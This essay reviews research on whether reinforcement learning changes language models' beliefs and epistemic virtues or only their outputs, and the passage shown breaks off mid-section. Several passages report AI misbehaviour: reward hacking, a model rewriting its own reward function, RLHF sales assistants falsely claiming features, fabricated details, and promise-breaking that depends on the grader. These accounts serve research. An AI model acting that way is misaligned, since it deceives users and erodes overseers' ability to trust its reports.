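# Can Reinforcement Learning Shape Beliefs and Epistemic Virtues, or Only Behaviour?

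## What do reward, belief and epistemic virtue mean for a trained system?

Reinforcement learning (RL) is a family of methods for training a system by trial and error. The system acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes higher-reward actions more likely. Early work on RL focused on games and control problems. Developers now also apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They do this after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next word across a vast body of text.

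Many people ask these models for facts, diagnoses and forecasts, so it matters whether RL changes what a model takes to be true or only what it writes. Part of the dispute is about what words mean. In this literature, "belief" has at least four meanings and "epistemic virtue" has two. Philosophers use "epistemic virtue" for a stable disposition that serves knowledge, such as honesty or willingness to look for evidence.

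### Reward and the update

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) introduces RL with a thermostat that receives a reward of +1 when the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Its policy gives the probability of each action (heater on or heater off) in each situation (the current temperature). The return is the total reward over an episode, and the expected return is the average return over all possible episodes, weighted by their probability. RL searches for the policy with the highest expected return. The thermostat starts by switching the heater at random and, after many episodes, ends up heating the room when it is cold, without anyone having given it a rule to do so.

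For a language model, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the policy is the neural network itself. The standard way to improve such a policy is the policy-gradient update:

$$\Delta\theta \propto \Psi_t \, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, and $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ is the probability the network gives to action $a_t$ in situation $s_t$. The gradient term is the direction to move the parameters to make that action more likely. $\Psi_t$ is a score for how well things turned out. The update makes the action more likely if the score is positive and less likely if it is negative.

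A common way to get the score is to sample several answers to the same question and compare each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. If a model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The right answer scores 1 − 0 = 1, and each wrong answer scores 0 − 1/3 = −1/3. If all four answers were right, or all four wrong, every score would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the problem.

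This formula has no separate term for truth, which can affect training only if the reward's designer makes the score depend on it. But training changes $\theta$, and the same parameters compute the network's internal representations as it produces an answer. An update based only on outputs can therefore change those representations too. Experiments have to settle whether it does.

Two kinds of reward dominate the training of language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward comes from a second network, the reward model, which learns to predict which replies people prefer. For example, people might compare two replies to a user who is panicking about tomorrow's presentation, one that tells the user to practise and stop overthinking and another that acknowledges the stress and suggests a single run-through tonight. The reward model learns from many such comparisons,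 and RL then trains the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. Lambert calls this signal at best a proxy for the real objective, which is why developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks the answer. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name, gives a fixed reward if the answer is verifiably correct and none otherwise. If the question is how many pencils there are in 12 boxes of 8, the program checks whether the answer is 96. A response that multiplies correctly and one that reaches 96 by luck get the same reward.

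### Four things called belief

Suppose a model reads a patient's record, and 30% of patients with such a record have chronic kidney disease. That 30% is the posterior, the probability that the evidence supports. The model answers "no" when asked whether this patient has the disease, which shows what it is disposed to assert. When asked for a probability, it writes 10%, which is its stated confidence. A classifier that reads the network's internal activity returns 40%, which is an estimate of an internal representation. Writers have called each of these four things the model's belief, but they need not agree.

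The posterior is a fact about the evidence, so an experimenter can find it without asking the model anything. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, estimated it for heart disease and diabetes by counting diagnoses within groups of at least 100 similar patients. The figure depends on which features define "similar", and it is silent about what the model made of the record. (When part of the world stays hidden over many steps, RL theorists call the running posterior a belief state.)

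A disposition to assert is the easiest thing to measure. Ward, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits*, treat belief as a consistent pattern of answers. They asked models about triples such as "birds have wings", "a blackbird is a bird" and "blackbirds have wings", and counted a model as coherent if it affirmed the third whenever it affirmed the other two. Fine-tuning a small Mistral model to follow instructions did not change its accuracy or coherence on this test. They concede that question-answering is a limited test. They also found that in some contexts a model's truthfulness mirrors that of its earlier answers in the conversation, so the disposition belongs to a model in a particular context and may not hold in another.

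A finer version uses probabilities that the network computes before it writes anything. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask a model "Is it the case that p?" and define its credence in p as the probability of assenting divided by the probability of assenting or dissenting. The simplest form counts only the first token. If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.2, with the rest going to evasions, the credence is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. The ratio ignores evasions, so a model that nearly always evades the question, with 0.03 on "yes" and 0.01 on "no", also has a credence of 0.75. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails for any model that has learned to lie.

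A model's stated confidence is a number in its output, so it is easy to collect, but training can easily distort it. We can check it against the model's choices. If the probability a model states reflects all the information it has about a patient, then learning which diagnosis it chose should not help predict the true one. Yamin and colleagues ran this test on four models and four medical tasks, and all sixteen combinations failed. In their phrase, the models "know more than they say". Adding the choice to the stated probability cut prediction error by an average of about 5% for GPT-5 at high reasoning effort and about 15% for Llama-4 Scout. A pass would have been weaker evidence than a failure, because a sufficiently skilled deceiver could pass.

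A model's choices can also be used to measure its beliefs. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: kidney screening, the hidden-role game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. They fitted a single number per case, which they interpreted as a degree of belief, and checked whether the number inferred from some answers predicted the others. For highly capable models, this number ranked outcomes correctly 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. For the best models, asking once for a probability recovered over 90% of that predictive power.

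Weaker models did worse. When Smolin and Wilder posed the same decision as a probability threshold of 33%, as a missed case being twice as bad as a false alarm, and as a bet at 2:1, these models often demanded more certainty for the bet. That might reflect a muddled belief or a dislike of risk, and choices alone cannot always separate the two. Sampling also complicates comparisons of a model before and after training. In two models that reasoned in writing first, about half the variation in stated probability for a given case came from which line of reasoning the model happened to sample.

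### Looking inside

To look for an internal representation, researchers use a different tool called a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property, such as truth, from a network's activations. They give the network statements they have labelled true or false, record the activations, and train the probe to recover the labels from the activations alone.

Probes meant to detect truth in a model's activations can detect something else. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) describes a well-known set of probes, by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, that scored over 80% on common facts. The training data contained "Penguins can fly" but no negated sentences like "Penguins cannot fly". When the test included negations, accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, even after the probes were trained on some other negated sentences. The probes had found something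 that correlated with truth in that dataset but not outside it. The experimenter also supplies the labels, so a probe may reveal information that someone could extract from the activations but that the model itself doesn't use.

Herrmann and Levinstein therefore set four requirements for calling a representation belief-like, and a representation can meet each one to a greater or lesser degree.

- **Accuracy.** The representation should be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, since true beliefs are meant to help explain why the model performs well. Accuracy alone is too weak. On any dataset with settled answers, "true" coincides with "easy to verify online".
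- **Coherence.** It should respect logic and survive rephrasing. If the model believes that Paris is in France and that Proust was French, it should believe the conjunction in either order. Experimenters can test this without knowing the answers, but properties such as "most Westerners believe it" can be coherent too.
- **Uniformity.** One method of decoding should work across subjects, from cities to numbers. The evidence here is mildly unfavourable: Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that the direction encoding truth differed between affirmative and negated statements about cities.
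- **Use.** The network should rely on the representation in producing its output. The test is to intervene. Push the internal state for "umbrellas keep people dry" towards false, and see whether the model starts recommending a newspaper in the rain.

It is an open question how strictly to apply the coherence requirement. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found little exact coherence in the models it examined and proposes using the formal theory to measure how far models depart from it. That seems sensible, since people also fail the exact standard. Use alone is also not enough to make a representation a belief. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) applies the four requirements to representations of emotion. Intervening on these representations changes how often models blackmail or flatter, but an emotion has no fact to be accurate about,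 so a representation can steer behaviour without being a belief. Later probe studies test several properties together. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025), for example, compared six methods across sixteen models on five criteria, including generalisation and response to manipulation.

Although a model's choices already predict well, there is still a reason to look inside it, because a model that consistently acted out a belief it did not hold would give the same answers as one that held it. Herrmann and Levinstein's original reason was that behaviour provides too little evidence, since a language model cannot collect on a bet and may not want the money. Smolin and Wilder's results weaken that reason considerably, at least for strong models facing one-off decisions.

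### Does training for truth turn representations into beliefs?

Meeting the four requirements shows that a state works like a belief, but Hofweber and colleagues ask for more. They argue that a belief differs from other representations in its standard of correctness. Someone who isn't head chef at a French restaurant can imagine being one without making a mistake, but if they believe they are one, the belief is defective simply because it is false.

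By this standard, a model fresh from pretraining has no beliefs, because the only function of its internal states is to help predict text. A false picture of the world would serve that function if it made the text easier to predict, and even an accurate world model would be correct only in the sense of being useful for prediction. Fine-tuning can change this function. If RLHF rewards truthful answers, training selects internal states for their contribution to truthfulness. Truth then becomes part of their function, and they can become beliefs.

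Herrmann and Levinstein, by contrast, argue that a system can still track truth even if truth was not its training objective. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, yet humans track the truth in some domains, some of the time. The two positions are compatible, because a state can be reliably accurate without having truth as its standard, and a state that does have that standard can still be wrong.

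The harder case for the argument is a reward based on approval. If a rater holds a mistaken view about a drug and marks answers by it, a false answer the rater accepts gets a higher reward than a true answer the rater rejects. Training then selects internal states for helping to produce answers the rater accepts. By the argument's own logic, acceptance is therefore the standard of correctness for those states, and a state that helped produce the false answer meets it. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that the real connection in RLHF may be to what the human giving feedback believes, but they leave the point for later work.

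A defender could say that the designers' purpose fixes the standard, whatever the raters do, just as a badly made thermometer is still for measuring temperature. Their treatment of training data leans this way, since they hold that text selected for its truth can give a model's states the aim of truth, while text that merely happens to be true cannot. But on this reading, the states count as beliefs because of what the developer intended, and that intention is no evidence that training made them more accurate. If selection fixes the standard instead, the conclusion is an empirical claim, but it holds only where the reward tracks the truth. RLVR comes closer to this than RLHF, though only for questions with a checkable answer, and it usually checks only the answer, not the steps that led to it.

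Approval-based reward does not necessarily make a model's internal representation of the world less accurate. A model rewarded for pleasing a mistaken rater does best if it can tell what is true, what the rater thinks, and what the rater can check. Herrmann and Levinstein observe that true beliefs are as useful for deceiving people as for telling them the truth. So when a well-informed model asserts falsehoods, which is the worst outcome for a user, the fault is in its disposition to assert, not in its internal representation.

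### Calibration and the two kinds of virtue

Calibration, or how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right, is the epistemic virtue that machine-learning researchers measure most easily. If a model answers ten questions with 70% confidence in each and gets seven right, its confidence matches its accuracy. If it had given 95% confidence each time and got the same seven right, it would be overconfident by 25 percentage points. Experiments need hundreds of questions rather than ten, because a perfectly calibrated model with 70% confidence gets exactly seven out of ten right only about 27% of the time.

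Calibration also doesn't require a model to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A model that assigns 70% to each of ten answers and gets seven right is calibrated, but its probabilities don't show which three are wrong. A model that assigned 100% to the seven right answers and 0% to the other three would be equally calibrated and far more useful. Proper scoring rules, which give the best expected score to a forecaster who reports the true probability, reward both calibration and the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. Calibration doesn't establish sincerity either. Yamin and colleagues point out that someone can hold miscalibrated beliefs in good faith. When they corrected the models' stated probabilities for calibration, the models' choices still carried information that the probabilities left out.

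Whether a calibrated model has an epistemic virtue depends on how virtue is defined. Ernest Sosa, who brought intellectual virtue into contemporary epistemology in "The Raft and the Pyramid" (1980), treats a virtue as a stable disposition that reliably produces true beliefs, such as good eyesight or good memory. In *A Virtue Epistemology* (2007), he compares a belief to an archer's shot, which can be accurate, can show skill, and at its best is accurate because of the skill. This reliabilist conception does not require the believer to care about truth.

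The responsibilist conception, named after Lorraine Code's work in the 1980s, treats intellectual virtues as character traits. Linda Zagzebski's *Virtues of the Mind* (1996) argues that a virtue such as open-mindedness requires both a motivation to gain knowledge and reliable success in gaining it. James Montmarquet's *Epistemic Virtue and Doxastic Responsibility* (1993) puts even more weight on motive. It defines the virtues as the traits that a person who wanted the truth would want to have, so a conscientious inquirer in a deceptive world could have them while getting most things wrong. A calibrated model that "wants" only its reward could meet Sosa's conditions for intellectual virtue, but not Zagzebski's or Montmarquet's.

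An experiment on outputs can test the reliabilist kind of virtue. It can measure how often a model is right, how well its confidence matches its record, and whether both hold up when the subject, wording or incentives change. A disposition that disappears when the reward is removed is not stable. Such an experiment cannot establish the responsibilist kind, because a system that cares about truth and one that cares about the grade give the same answers wherever the grader is right. Questions on which the grader is known to be wrong can distinguish the two. A model that gives the grader's answer to these questions was not guided by truth. One that gives the true answer has passed a harder test of reliability, but it may have been following some other cue, such as signs that it was being tested. To get closer to motive, an experimenter would have to intervene separately on the model's representations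 of what is true and of what the grader rewards, and see which intervention changes the answer.

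## Why might maximising reward fail to produce truth-seeking?

Critics of RL often treat three separate complaints as one. The first is that the target is wrong, because people can approve of a falsehood and a program can pass a test without doing what the test was meant to check. The second is that the signal is too coarse, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a justified answer. The third is that reward depends only on outputs, so it treats internal states alike whenever they lead to the same words. A better-designed reward could fix the first two problems, but it would still depend only on outputs.

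### Approval can come apart from truth

DeVilling (2025) argues in *The Polite Liar* that RLHF trains models to be indifferent to truth. The argument draws on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit: a liar has to keep track of the truth to hide it, whereas a bullshitter cares only about making an impression. According to DeVilling, raters prefer full, confident replies and mark down "I don't know", and RLHF trains the model to follow this preference. For example, when asked when a parcel will arrive, a model with no access to shipping data replies that it should take three to five business days. DeVilling blames the reward, in which "truth carries no gradient", rather than any intent to deceive, and denies that the model has beliefs at all.

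The argument is strongest when raters cannot check the answer. A true delivery date and an invented one look the same to them and get the same reward, so nothing in training favours the true one. An honest "I don't know" looks worse than either. This can happen even if every rater values truth.

Where raters catch some errors, "no gradient" is too strong. Suppose a rater gives 1 to an answer that looks good, 0 to an answer in which they spot an error, and some value $h$ to "I don't know". If the model has probability $p$ of being right and the rater spots a fraction $d$ of errors, the expected reward for answering is

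$$1 - d(1-p)$$

If an answer has a 10% chance of being right ($p = 0.1$) and raters spot 20% of errors ($d = 0.2$), the expected reward for answering is 0.82. A model that is probably wrong therefore still maximises reward by answering, unless raters value "I don't know" at more than 0.82. If raters spot 90% of errors, the figure drops to 0.19. Expected reward rises with $p$ at a rate of $d$, so training favours true answers unless raters spot no errors. But the effect will be small for obscure citations and specialist questions, where users most need the model to be right.

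*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, calls a proxy reward unhackable if raising the expected return on it can never lower the expected return on the true reward. The paper shows that leaving terms out of the true reward, or ignoring fine distinctions between similar outcomes, usually doesn't produce an unhackable proxy. Approval leaves out accuracy wherever the rater can't see it, so there will usually be some change of policy that raises approval at the expense of truth, though training may not find it.

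In *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues trained models from three families against two reward models of matched accuracy, neither of which verified facts. One favoured confident specifics, and models trained on it made up details about nonexistent entities in 97 to 100% of tests. The other favoured displays of diligence, and models trained on it deflected 67 to 98% of factual questions. This supports DeVilling's claim about indifference to truth, since a model that deflects factual questions wholesale is no more guided by truth than one that makes things up. It does not support the claim about confidence, since evasion can win approval too.

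DeVilling's paper offers weaker evidence because it is conceptual and reports no new data. In one of its examples, evaluators preferred a chatbot's medical replies to physicians' for quality and empathy, but nobody independently assessed accuracy. This shows how easily people can collect approval ratings without checking accuracy, but it doesn't show that training on approval made any model less truthful.

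The paper's most useful distinction is between calibration and humility. Suppose a calibrated model has 70% confidence in each of 50 trivia answers and gets 35 right. If every reply reads "The answer is X", the user never sees the 70% and gets 15 false answers stated as fact. DeVilling would judge replies by the ratio of the confidence they express to the evidence that supports them, with 1 as the ideal, but concedes that how to measure the evidence is unsolved. If a calibrated model can give overconfident replies, then those replies are not evidence that RLHF damaged its beliefs, which limits the paper's critique.

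### A lucky guess earns full marks

Replacing raters with an answer key removes their blind spots, but a score of right or wrong is still crude. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 and anything else, including "I don't know", earns 0. A model with probability $p$ of being right then faces this choice:

$$E[\text{answer}] = p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p \;\ge\; 0 = E[\text{abstain}]$$

If wrong answers and abstentions both score zero, answering scores higher on average than abstaining unless the answer has no chance of being right. A model guessing a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. On 1,000 such questions it will get about three right and 997 wrong, and still outscore a model that admits ignorance every time.

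The same thing happens in a training update that scores each attempt by comparing its reward with the average of the others. Suppose a model abstains three times and guesses once. If the guess is wrong, all four rewards are 0 and the update changes nothing. If it is right, the guess gets a positive score and each abstention gets a negative score. An abstention can never score above zero, because its reward is 0 and the average of the others is never below 0. Training can therefore make abstention rarer on such questions but cannot directly reinforce it.

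Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, prove that abstaining is never the best response when a grader marks answers only as right or wrong. This holds whatever the test-taker believes about which answers the grader will accept, provided that it would accept at least one. They use this result to explain why hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models state with confidence, persist. They trace the origin of hallucinations to pretraining.

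Any text generator can be used to classify statements as valid if it gives them a probability above a threshold, and invalid otherwise. Kalai and colleagues consider this classifier's error rate on an even mix of true statements and random errors. They prove that the generator's own error rate must be at least roughly twice as high, as long as errors far outnumber valid statements and the generator is calibrated in a weak sense that pretraining encourages. A good model can tell valid spellings from invalid ones because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, and a model that cannot tell true birthdays from false ones will produce false ones, even if every sentence it trained on was true. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Models rarely get country capitals wrong, because every capital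 appears many times in the training data.

This gives a rival explanation for DeVilling's parcel. We should expect a model fresh from pretraining to invent a delivery date too, before any rater has rewarded it for doing so. Kalai and colleagues list RLHF among the methods that reduce hallucination. They think the problem persists because developers compare models by accuracy, which gives no credit for abstaining. Of ten influential benchmarks they examined, only one gave even minimal credit for expressing uncertainty, and under its instructions "I don't know" might still score lower than a fair answer containing factual errors.

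They illustrate the incentive by testing two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, once in the standard form and once with an added instruction that encouraged guessing.

| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini, standard | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, standard | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, encouraged to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
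| GPT-5-mini, encouraged to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

On the standard test, o4-mini answered more questions correctly than GPT-5-mini but also gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. The large difference in their error rates therefore came mostly from their willingness to guess, which is a disposition to assert, and hardly at all from differences in knowledge.

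In another experiment, Kalai and colleagues had four leading models answer each question twice and abstain if the answers were inconsistent. For GPT-5, this cut wrong answers from about 44% to 14%. It also cut right answers from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the method.

These experiments tested finished models and did not train any. The inference from what accuracy scores favour to what models learn assumes that developers optimise for those scores throughout development. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the work, blamed training and evaluation procedures together. The 2026 version puts more weight on evaluation and proposes that questions should state the penalty for a wrong answer. Vempala, a co-author, directly blames post-training in a talk also titled *Why Language Models Hallucinate*,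 because it penalises "I don't know" as heavily as an error. The argument does not need this assumption about developers for RLVR, because the all-or-nothing reward in *Tulu 3* is the reward in the inequality.

Rewarding answers only as right or wrong hinders learning good methods less than it hinders learning to abstain. On a single four-option question, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful solution. Over many questions, guessing earns 0.25 on average, while a method that works 90% of the time earns 0.9, so training favours the method. A right-or-wrong reward can therefore select for reliability, which Sosa's kind of virtue requires. But it cannot distinguish a sound method from a shortcut that is equally accurate on the training questions and fails elsewhere.

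### What reward scores and what training changes

Reward depends only on outputs, and this holds for any reward computed from a model's answers, however well designed. For a single situation $s$, the expected return is

$$J(\theta) = \sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, R(s,a)$$

The expected return depends on the parameters $\theta$ only through the output probabilities $\pi_\theta$. Two networks with the same output probabilities therefore have the same expected return, whatever goes on inside them.

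It doesn't follow that RL can change only behaviour, and the gradient term in the policy-gradient update shows why. For the parameters $\theta_\ell$ of an internal layer with activations $h_\ell$, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta}{\partial \theta_\ell} = \frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta}{\partial h_\ell}\,\frac{\partial h_\ell}{\partial \theta_\ell}$$

The gradient is generally nonzero for any layer that influences the output, so an update based only on the answer changes weights throughout the network.

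A network with two weights shows the difference. The input is 1, the first weight $w_1$ produces an internal activation $h = w_1$, and the second produces a score $w_2 h$, which the logistic function turns into the probability of answering "yes". Network A has $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = 2$, and network B has $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. Both have a score of 2 and output "yes" 88% of the time, so they have the same expected reward. Suppose both output "yes" and receive a reward of 1. With a step size of 1, $w_1$ increases by $(1 - 0.88)\,w_2$, so the internal activation rises from 1 to about 1.24 in A and from 2 to about 2.12 in B. The reward depended only on the output and was the same for both networks, but the internal activation changed twice as much in A as in B.

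The chain rule also indicates which internal states reward can affect directly. If the output does not depend on a representation, $\partial \log \pi_\theta / \partial h_\ell$ is zero for that representation, which then changes only as a side effect of changes to parameters it shares with other representations. If the network relies on the representation, as Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement demands, training acts on it directly. But this need not make a representation of truth more accurate. Under this formula, a reward for pleasing a mistaken rater could either distort the representation or leave it alone and change how later layers turn it into words.

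Training cannot select between policies that behave identically during training. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) recall a game-playing agent that developers rewarded for collecting a coin, but which learned to run to the right instead. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* points out that the same behaviour in training can lead to very different outcomes in deployment, depending on what motivated it.

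### Does a trained model pursue its reward?

Some critics go further and assume that a system trained to maximise reward will want reward and care about truth only as a means to it. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) disputes this and describes reward as "chiselling" patterns of thought into a network. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The presses strengthen whatever led the robot to do it, such as recognising rubbish and reaching for it. If the robot later works out that the button causes these changes, it has no evident reason to seize the button, because its training never reinforced thoughts about it.

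Turner argues that training can select for high reward without producing systems that aim at it, just as evolution selected for reproductive fitness without producing creatures that aim at fitness. Selection for reward is also equally strong selection for whatever always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, then training selects for reaching red objects as strongly as for getting reward.

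If the true answer and the rewarded answer coincide throughout training, selecting for reward also selects for tracking truth. So being trained on reward doesn't imply that a model cares only about reward. But this doesn't show that training produces truth-seekers, because it selects just as strongly for predicting what the grader will reward.

Some critics of Turner's essay argued that rewards are imperfect in practice and sometimes favour actions that don't complete the task. In those cases, a system that understands its situation earns more reward by choosing what it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should gradually favour systems that aim for reward. Turner's defenders replied that a system might come to care about the task early in training, while completing it still earns the most reward, and later resist any change to that aim.

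Others pointed out that a simple training method can produce a system that pursues reward. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. A basic network learns to pull the left lever, and if the reward moves to the right one, it keeps pulling the left until further training corrects it. A network that remembers its past rewards, and has trained through many such swaps, can switch levers after several failures without any change to its weights. To do this, it has to keep track of which lever currently gives the reward. Turner had limited the claim to one family of training methods, but a method in that family can produce the network with memory.

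By 2025 developers had reported many cases of "reward hacking", such as models writing the expected test results into their code instead of solving the problem, and some readers took these as a refutation of Turner's argument. In December 2025 Turner replied that the term covers both finding an unintended way to satisfy a specification, which models often do, and trying to increase the reward signal for its own sake, for example by rewriting the reward function. He cited an Anthropic experiment in which Claude rewrote its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But he now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, because language models learn about reward in pretraining and RL may reinforce the thoughts about reward they already have.

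The distinction is sound, but it should not reassure anyone who wants truth-seeking models, because a model that has learned to make tests pass by any means can disregard whether its program works without wanting reward. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suggests that, whether or not a model wants reward, we should expect training to produce patterns of thought that lead to behaviour which causes those patterns to be selected. Caring about the task, about passing tests or about reward can each do this, and which one develops depends on the rewards and on what the model already understands.

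Højmark and colleagues tested for one of these possibilities. They took an early and a late checkpoint from an RL run that OpenAI had used to improve its o3 model's capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned copies of each checkpoint on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and in the other the preferences were reversed. They then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. The early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For the late checkpoint, the figures were 87% and 9%.

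These results don't contradict Turner's narrow claim, since no model tampered with its reward, and the method cannot show whether a model values the grader's approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. They do show that RL changed what the model's promise-keeping depended on, as well as how often it kept its promises. The late checkpoint was more honest than the earlier one when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty, but far less honest when it had learned the opposite. A test using a grader known to reward honesty would therefore have identified the wrong model as the trustworthy one.

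## When training changes what a model says, do its internal beliefs change?

To test whether RL changes what a model believes, an experimenter has to measure the model's beliefs separately from its answers, both before and after training. In *Machine Bullshit*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried this in a simulated online shop.

### A sales assistant trained to please

Each of the shop's 1,200 scenarios offers three products, such as televisions. The customer sees only the prices and asks about a feature they need, such as an OLED screen. The assistant's prompt also includes a table of the products' attributes. Liang and colleagues wrote three versions of the cheapest product's entry in each scenario, with the feature present, unspecified or absent. They chose the cheapest product because finding the feature at the lowest price pleases the customer most, which gives the assistant the most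 to gain by saying yes.

They compared two small Llama models with versions trained with RLHF for immediate customer satisfaction. Another language model read each reply and recorded what the assistant claimed. After RLHF, the share of Llama-3-8b's replies claiming that the product had the feature rose in all three conditions.

| Entry in the assistant's table | Claimed the feature before RLHF | Claimed the feature after RLHF |
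|---|---|---|
| Present | 87.5% | 97.8% |
| Unspecified | 20.9% | 84.5% |
| Absent | 11.8% | 67.9% |

Llama-2-7b changed in much the same way. To find out what the models took to be true, Liang and colleagues asked them separately whether the product had the feature. The model had to reply "1" for yes or "2" for no, and the probability it gave to "1" as the first token counted as its internal belief, $p$. Their Bullshit Index measures how little a model's claims depend on $p$:

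$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r|, \qquad r = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_0}{\sigma_p}\sqrt{q(1-q)}$$

Here $\mu_1$ is the model's average belief when it claims yes, $\mu_0$ is its average belief when it claims no, $\sigma_p$ is the standard deviation of its beliefs, $q$ is the share of claims that are yes, and $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. Suppose a model's belief is 90% for five products and 10% for another five. If it says yes to the first five and no to the rest, $r$ is 1 and the index is 0. If its beliefs stay the same but it says yes to every product except one of the 10% ones, $r$ falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67. A consistent liar has an $r$ of −1, so its index is also 0, in keeping with Frankfurt's distinction between lying and bullshit.

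RLHF raised the index by 0.285. Liang and colleagues infer that the model had become "uncommitted" to reporting the truth and was mostly not confused about it. After training, the model often claimed that a product had a feature even when its measured belief in that feature was low. If the model had come to believe those claims, its measured belief would have been high.

The index alone can't support this inference, because a correlation doesn't measure how far apart the beliefs are. In the ten-product example, beliefs of 60% and 40% would give the same index of 0.67 as beliefs of 90% and 10%. A model would also have a high index if its beliefs no longer bore any relation to the products and it said yes to nearly everything. The index compares beliefs only with claims, so to rule out confusion we would need to compare the beliefs with the product table before and after training.

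A more basic objection is that first-token probabilities are themselves outputs, computed by the same parameters that RLHF updates. Liang and colleagues treat the model's answer to a second question, asked in a quiz format that the training did not reward, as its internal belief. RLHF may have changed how the model talks to customers more than how it answers quizzes. The quiz also had no "unspecified" option, although that was the correct answer in a third of the scenarios. Because the product table was in the prompt, the model needed only to read carefully to score well. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that token probabilities may not fully capture a model's uncertainty. Their result does show a mismatch between what the model tends to assert to customers and what it tends to assert in the quiz, where it is more reliable.

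### Reading belief without asking

A probe doesn't depend on the model's answers, but it may detect something other than truth, as the probes that failed on negated sentences did. Deception makes this harder to rule out. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) considers probes fitted on conversations in which the model is supposed to answer truthfully. There, the true answer is always the one the task prescribes, so the probe could have learned to detect either. When the task prescribes a lie, the probe can rank false answers above true ones, even though the truth can still be recovered from the same activations. An experimenter who trusted the probe would wrongly conclude that the model no longer represented which answers were true.

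RL can also move a representation without destroying it. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) examined how networks distinguish reasoning tasks from factual recall. After training with GRPO, a form of RL that compares several sampled answers to the same question, a probe could still detect the distinction. But the direction that encoded it had shifted. The average cosine between the old and new directions was about 0.45, where 1 means no change and 0 means no relation. A probe fitted before training can therefore miss information that a probe refitted afterwards would find.

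Results can depend heavily on whether a probe is kept fixed or refitted during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, used public checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model from an RL run on coding problems. They gave the model lists that paired names with tasks and trained probes to recover the task for a given name. Over the run, the accuracy of a fixed probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714. When they refitted the probe, accuracy fell only to 0.792, so about half of the apparent loss came from the representation moving. The remaining loss is modest evidence that RL changed what a simple probe can recover from the network, though the probes tested for pairings in a prompt, not beliefs about the world.

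A probe that finds the correct answer when the model answers wrongly doesn't show that the network discarded the truth on the way to its answer. Ravulapalli and Chadha give a counterexample in which a model picks the higher-scoring of two answers. The first answer always scores 0, and the second scores −1 if it is correct and −2 if it isn't. The model always picks the first answer, so it is wrong whenever the second is correct. A probe of its activations could identify the correct answer every time, but so could anyone who looked at the second score, because the information reached the output scores without changing which one was highest.

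### Playing a part and changing one's mind

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) used both probes and behavioural tests, because each can mislead. They had models adopt fifteen historical personas, including Charles Darwin. For each persona, they wrote false statements that the person would have believed, such as that light waves travel through a "luminiferous aether", and false statements on the same topics that the person would have rejected. They scaled the probe so that, for each model, false statements scored 0 on average and true statements scored 1.

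Their behavioural tests measured how firmly a model held to a false claim. In one, they presented the claim as the model's own statement and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In the other, they asked a question whose answer depended on the claim and checked whether the model used the claim in its reasoning.

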